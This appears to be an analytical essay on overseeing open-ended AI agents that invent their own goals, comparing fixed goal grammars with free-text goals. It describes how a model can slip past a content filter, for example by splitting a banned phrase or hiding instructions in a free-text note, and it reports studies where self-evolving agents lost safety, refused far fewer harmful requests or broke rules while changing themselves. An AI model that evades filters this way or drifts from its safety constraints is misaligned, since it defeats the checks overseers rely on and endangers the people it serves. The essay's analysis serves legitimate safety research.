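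General code offers far more ways around a filter. If a filter rejects programs that contain "spray can", the model can write `"spray" + " can"`, or pick out the object by its weight. It might also get past the filter unintentionally, for instance by writing a goal about heating every metal object in the kitchen. Valid Python is also a fixed form, but it places almost no limits on a goal's content.

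A single free-text slot can let harmful instructions through a strict grammar. Suppose the designer extends the template to "VERB the OBJECT at the PLACE, with this note: NOTE" and lets the language model write a note of up to twenty words. The robot could then propose "heat the soup at the stove, with this note: put the spray can in the pan first". A mask that enforces the grammar would accept this goal, because the grammar allows any words in the note.

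*Decode-Time Grammars* offers a way to measure this. At each step t, the mask admits a set of tokens Mₜ, and the freedom it leaves is

free bits = Σₜ log₂ |Mₜ|

where |Mₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. If every word is one token, the original template has log₂ 3 + log₂ 10 + log₂ 5 ≈ 7.2 bits of freedom. Fixed words such as "the" add nothing. A twenty-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 adds 20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits, so almost 98 per cent of the freedom is in the note. The measure counts options and says nothing about how dangerous they are, but it would show a designer which part of a goal most needs checking.

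Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, has a slot like this. Its induction tasks place no restrictions on the message that accompanies the examples. The solver reads the message, but its reward depends only on whether its program gives the right outputs for the hidden examples. A strange message could influence how the solver reasons without changing what counts as success. In the kitchen example, the note would be more dangerous if the reward also depended on it, because the robot could then be rewarded for putting the spray can in the pan.

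## Whether more expressive goals must mean weaker oversight

Every design tried so far that combines a fixed goal grammar with free-text goals either excludes some goals or leaves overseers unable to make some checks. This tradeoff may be specific to those designs, or it may apply to any agent that keeps inventing goals.

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues described the problem as a tension between creativity and control. They compared two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find, so discoveries come quickly, but some may be weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which would probably slow progress badly.

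Control over an open-ended system is also indirect. The designer sets the incentives and the surroundings, much as a regulator does for an economy, but doesn't specify the results. In biology, this kind of control has both succeeded and failed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension between open-endedness and control.

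### Selective discovery

They propose a test called selective discovery, in which a search program receives a list of wanted outcomes and a list of forbidden ones. It must find good solutions for every wanted outcome without ever finding a good solution for a forbidden one. The program keeps an archive with one cell for each kind of outcome, like the archive Davidson and colleagues used for games, and the designer steers the search by choosing which cells supply the material for new attempts. In a simpler version, the search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

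For the kitchen robot, the wanted list might include hot soup and the forbidden list a hot spray can. The robot can't learn to avoid heating the can by doing it once and receiving a penalty, because even one heating fails the test. It has to work out from earlier attempts which new ones might lead to a forbidden outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using similarities in meaning between outcomes as a guide. But wanted and forbidden skills can be very similar, so a robot that can put a pan on the stove has little more to learn before it can put a spray can there.

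The test would measure how many wanted outcomes the search loses, or how much longer it takes, to reach a given level of confidence that it will never produce a forbidden one. A grammar that leaves out forbidden goals could still fail the test, because the robot could heat the can by accident while practising something else. Like any blocklist, the forbidden list also misses harms that nobody foresaw.

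### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues argue in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper that the trade-off is inherent. They reason that novelty makes later outputs harder to predict, so a safety judgement made now may fail later, and that nobody can maximize speed, novelty and safety together.

Sheth and colleagues start from the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer who stops studying a system always has a higher average prediction error on the system's later outputs. They conclude that the observer also assigns those outputs a lower average probability.

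An overseer's average error in predicting a robot's goals can grow because of rare, extreme surprises, even if the robot is otherwise easy to predict. Suppose the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the overseer gave to the goal the robot went on to choose. On Monday, the overseer always gives that goal a probability of 50 per cent, so the average error is 0.69. On Friday, the overseer gives it 99 per cent in nine cases out of ten and one in a million in the tenth. The average error doubles to 1.39, although the average probability rises to 89 per cent. An overseer may find rare surprises no more comforting than a general loss of predictability, but they call for a different response, such as limiting the damage that any one action can do.

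The condition also describes an observer who has stopped watching. Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching does better. This supports continuous oversight and doesn't show that oversight must fail.

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting behaviour. But AlphaGo had a fixed reward, and expert players still couldn't predict its moves, though they could predict that it would usually win. An overseer needs to be able to predict the harmful features of behaviour, and these may be few.

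Unpredictable behaviour need not be harmful either. A robot that folded napkins into increasingly strange shapes could surprise its owner for years without hurting anyone. A robot that heated a spray can every Friday would be dangerous even though its owner could predict what it would do.

### Whether a safety judgement expires

Sheth and colleagues write Rₜ(A) for the harm that an overseer expects from output A, given everything the overseer knows at time t. The output is acceptable if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety judgement fails over time if, for some t < t′ < t*,

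Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε

In words, an earlier output looks safe enough, but a later one exceeds the accepted level of risk.

Both estimates use what the overseer knows at time t. Read literally, the formula describes an overseer who already expects the later output to be too dangerous and could therefore forbid it. Sheth and colleagues worry about the case where the overseer approves the later output now but would reject it after learning more, so that Rₜ(Aₜ*) ≤ ε but Rₛ(Aₜ*) > ε at some later time s.

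The published formula also fits agents with very few goals. A robot whose only goals are to wipe a mug on Monday and heat a spray can on Tuesday satisfies it. Sheth and colleagues concede that a parallel formula, for alignment with human values, can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The published formula can't be either, because the definition of open-endedness doesn't include harm.

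Experiments give this step better support. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained with Absolute Zero on programming tasks they generated themselves. Every model gave fewer safe responses after training. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety drifted downward throughout. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) suggests that the training loop may reinforce risky habits because nobody corrects the intermediate reasoning.

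These results show that a safety test can go out of date, but they don't show that self-chosen goals are the cause. Shao and colleagues also studied a coding agent that saved strategies from past work in its memory while its network stayed fixed. The agent worked on an existing set of programming tasks rather than inventing its own, and after three rounds the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. An agent with an approved list of goals may therefore need repeated testing as much as one with free-text goals.

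### Speed, novelty and safety

The last part of the argument is a three-way tradeoff between speed, novelty and safety. Sheth and colleagues write that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces new things, novelty is how original those things are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints.

They illustrate this with OpenClaw, a software agent whose users share skills through a public registry. Within 60 days of its launch it had reportedly passed 300,000 users, and the registry had grown to more than 5,400 skills. A security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities.

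This rapid growth with poor security fits the triangle. But nobody measured how novel the skills were, and there is no comparison with a registry that grew more slowly or had less novel skills. Ordinary software has vulnerabilities too. The triangle is supported by an argument and one example, but no experiment has yet measured how its three quantities relate.

More expressive goals also do not necessarily weaken oversight when a system's design can still be improved. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and proposes its own practice goals. For each skill, the agent records what worked, what failed and which conditions must hold before it may use the skill again. Compared with earlier methods of learning skills, this method cut the proportion of unsafe skills by 57.1 per cent and raised task success by an average of 19 per cent.

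Slowing down is one way to allow more expressive goals without weakening oversight. An owner who read for an hour a day could review the 9,000 goals from one run of LMA3 in 75 days. The robot would learn slowly, but it could still learn unusual things.

Waiting for human review causes much longer delays when a discovery takes many attempts. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing bins. Reading every attempt, at thirty seconds each, would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. It would make more sense to let such a search run in isolation and review only the programs that people mean to use. This approach would not work for a household robot that practises in the house, because its attempts are not isolated.

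### Budgets, rules and understanding

Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity budgets, which limit how much each output may differ from the one before it so that reviewers can keep up. An owner could require each new goal to differ from an approved one by a single word or phrase. This would make reviewing easier, but such a small change can still make a safe goal dangerous, as when "heat the soup at the stove" becomes "heat the spray can at the stove".

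A related proposal addresses this problem by keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. This requires a measure of distance that reflects how dangerous a new behaviour is as well as how different it is. In a simple environment, a designer might specify that measure exactly. For goals in ordinary language, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate it, but this brings back the errors of screening.

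They also recommend rules that an agent must never break, while accepting that no set of rules covers every kind of harm. Ahn and colleagues tested a language model that proposes tasks for robots in deliberately hazardous scenes. Without written rules, 18 per cent of its proposals were safe and feasible, compared with 70 per cent when the rules were in its prompt. The goals were free text in both cases, so safety improved a great deal with no change in how the model could express them. Even with the rules, three in ten proposals were still unsafe or infeasible.

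Better rules may help further. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes an automatic process that amends written rules to add nuance. The best generated rules reached 84.3 per cent alignment on a test of what people consider safe and desirable, a higher score than human-written rules achieved. The generated rules are still readable, so an owner can change them.

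Hughes and colleagues defend open-endedness but want safety work to proceed alongside it. For agents that act in the world, they suggest safe exploration methods and penalties for large side effects. They also want systems to explain what they produce to people and to alert overseers to anything unexpected and important. Because some failures will be impossible to foresee, they recommend systems that learn from each failure and become safer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar view, that safety has to develop together with capability.

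A direct argument against a built-in trade-off between expressive goals and oversight comes from the definition of open-endedness, which requires that an observer can learn from what a system produces. If people can no longer understand what it produces, the system is no longer open-ended from their point of view. On this account, open-endedness and oversight both depend on people understanding the system.

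This is a good reason to build systems that people can follow, but it doesn't guarantee control. An overseer can fully understand a dangerous plan and have no way to stop it. Understanding may also come too late, because the history that people learn from may already include the accident. Learning from failures is a reasonable policy only when the failures do little damage.

Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting isn't evidence of lasting safety, since groups can also amplify failures. Other researchers point out that open-ended methods make models more robust by generating difficult test cases. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit, but say that the same methods can produce failures outside the tested range.

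The third view is that constraints on such systems will either fail or remove what makes the systems valuable. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety analysis rather than broad restrictions. This addresses the worry about excessive caution, but not the claim that constraints won't work. The results from *SkillHarness* and from the robots' written rules are a better answer, because in both cases constraints made agents safer and still let them propose their own goals.

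### How the balance changes with the stakes

Sheth and colleagues accept weaker safety guarantees in art and games but want tighter limits on exploration in robotics and science until oversight improves. How strict the limits should be depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake.

In a game such as Crafter, the world resets after every attempt, so free-text goals do little harm even when many are foolish. But what the agent learns may affect its behavior outside the game. Absolute Zero's tasks were programming exercises, yet the models trained on them became less safe on general tests. Developers who plan to use the same network for another job should judge the training by what could go wrong in that job.

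A simulated kitchen is a good place to let a robot choose its goals, because testers can record every fire without putting anyone at risk. The robot becomes dangerous when it moves to a real kitchen. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training it in a rough simulation and testing it in a more accurate one. This is cheaper than testing in real homes, but it leaves some differences between simulated and real kitchens undetected.

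Household simulations also show that making agents safer can reduce their performance when people assign all the goals. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews a test with 161 scenarios in which prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to complete their tasks. In another test, agents refused only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions. Restricting how an agent words its own goals wouldn't solve either problem.

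Some mistakes a real home robot makes can't be undone. Baldassarre and colleagues give a reason to think that limits can make such a robot more useful as well as safer. In a laboratory with few objects, most of what a curious robot learns will match some later request. A home offers far more to explore, so the robot benefits from directing its practice toward a stated purpose, such as sorting fruit into containers. The designer can also add permanent purposes, such as not hurting people, that apply whatever the owner asks for.

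Baldassarre and colleagues present this as a formal framework that doesn't address the wider problem of human values. The robot would also be less prepared for requests that its stated purposes don't cover. But for an owner with a few steady needs, a narrower goal space might barely reduce the robot's usefulness.

Constant supervision is a poor substitute at home, because people buy household robots partly to avoid having to watch them. A company can pay for the kind of supervision Ahn and colleagues used, in which each person watched three to five mobile robots at a time, or up to eight stationary ones.

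An agent with access to email or money can do lasting damage in seconds, because a disclosure can't be undone. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a personal assistant with a fictional user's messages, finances and health records. Some agents could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, while matching agents could not. The self-changing agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but they also had safety failures that the fixed agents avoided.

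The work could be finished without those failures, since every safety test had a solution that broke no rule. The results don't show how often such failures happen in daily use, because Das and colleagues searched for them deliberately and began with tests that the unchanging agent had passed. The agent changed itself, but users assigned its tasks, so the results don't cover agents that pick their own goals.

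A goal grammar would offer less protection here than in the kitchen. "Send the insurance record to the contact" is reasonable if the contact is a clinic but breaches privacy if it is an employer. The owner would gain more from a program that blocks certain recipients, or from approving each payment above a set amount.

### The missing experiment

A fair comparison of what agents learn from a grammar and from free text would cover only half of the trade-off. Researchers would also have to count the forbidden goals that each agent pursued and the hours that people spent on review. They could train copies of one agent in a simulated kitchen, each with a different goal generator:

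| Goal generator | What reviewers spend time on |
|---|---|
| approved list | reading every goal once |
| grammar with forbidden patterns removed | choosing the words and writing the patterns |
| vocabulary that grows with approval | judging each new word and its definition |
| free text with a screen | writing the rules and reading the goals that the screen stops |
| free text without a screen | nothing before the agent acts |

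Every version of the agent in the experiment should use the same reward function. Otherwise, the free-text agent might do worse only because a language model scored its attempts badly.

The simulator would log the goals each agent pursued and, as selective discovery requires, any forbidden outcomes that happened by accident. The review hours should include the time needed to design a grammar, since writing one could take a month.

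Half of the forbidden outcomes should stay hidden from the people who write the lists, patterns and rules. The visible half would test how well each design prevents known harms, and the hidden half would test how well it prevents harms that nobody anticipated. An approved list might do better on the hidden half than a screen based on a list of prohibitions, but no one has measured by how much.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest studying open-ended systems in general by stopping a run partway, copying it and continuing the copies with different random choices. If copies of the free-text agent went on to pursue very different forbidden goals, overseers who reviewed one household's robot would learn little about a neighbour's.

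Plotting the number of skills each agent has against the number of forbidden goals it pursues, with equal review hours, would show what each design gives up. If agents with more skills always pursued more forbidden goals, the trade-off would look real for present methods. If one design had more skills and pursued fewer forbidden goals, an owner could switch to it without losing skills or weakening oversight. Neither result would prove anything about designs not yet invented.

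*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) says that letting agents generate their own tasks, rather than assigning them, creates fundamental trade-offs. It also lists suitable measures, including how quickly an agent adapts and the share of test cases in which it meets set safety criteria. Recent experiments cover several parts of the comparison between fixed goal grammars and free-text goals, but not all of it.

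Shao and colleagues tracked safety as agents trained on their own tasks, but did not compare them with a matching agent trained on a fixed list. Das and colleagues compared matched agents, but the difference they tested was whether an agent could change itself. Molinaro and colleagues compared several goal choosers, but only in one environment, where every goal was a harmless potion.

*SkillHarness* comes closer, because it measures both safety and success in an agent that sets its own goals. Each goal is an instruction in ordinary language with one of nine fixed labels, such as "search", "edit" or "delete". The labels help the agent practise a range of skills, but "delete" could mean removing a duplicate row or erasing someone's records, and a safety policy has to distinguish between the two. Chen and colleagues compare their whole method with other ways of learning skills, so their main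 results don't show what would happen if the same agent wrote its goals more or less freely.

Ahn and colleagues' 2024 study is still the most direct comparison of a template with free text. They placed a robot in front of five scenes and collected 75 proposals from each of three generators. A template that paired a random verb with a visible object produced feasible tasks 52 per cent of the time, with failures such as "open keyboard". A language model produced feasible tasks 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers also gave it a theme, such as gardening, 77 per cent of its tasks were feasible and 61 per cent fitted the theme, compared with 27 per cent for the template.

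The template was a weak baseline, since a grammar that allowed only sensible pairs would have avoided "open keyboard". The test also scored the proposals, not what a robot learned from practising them. Ahn and colleagues then measured how safe the language model's proposals were, but not how safe the template's were.
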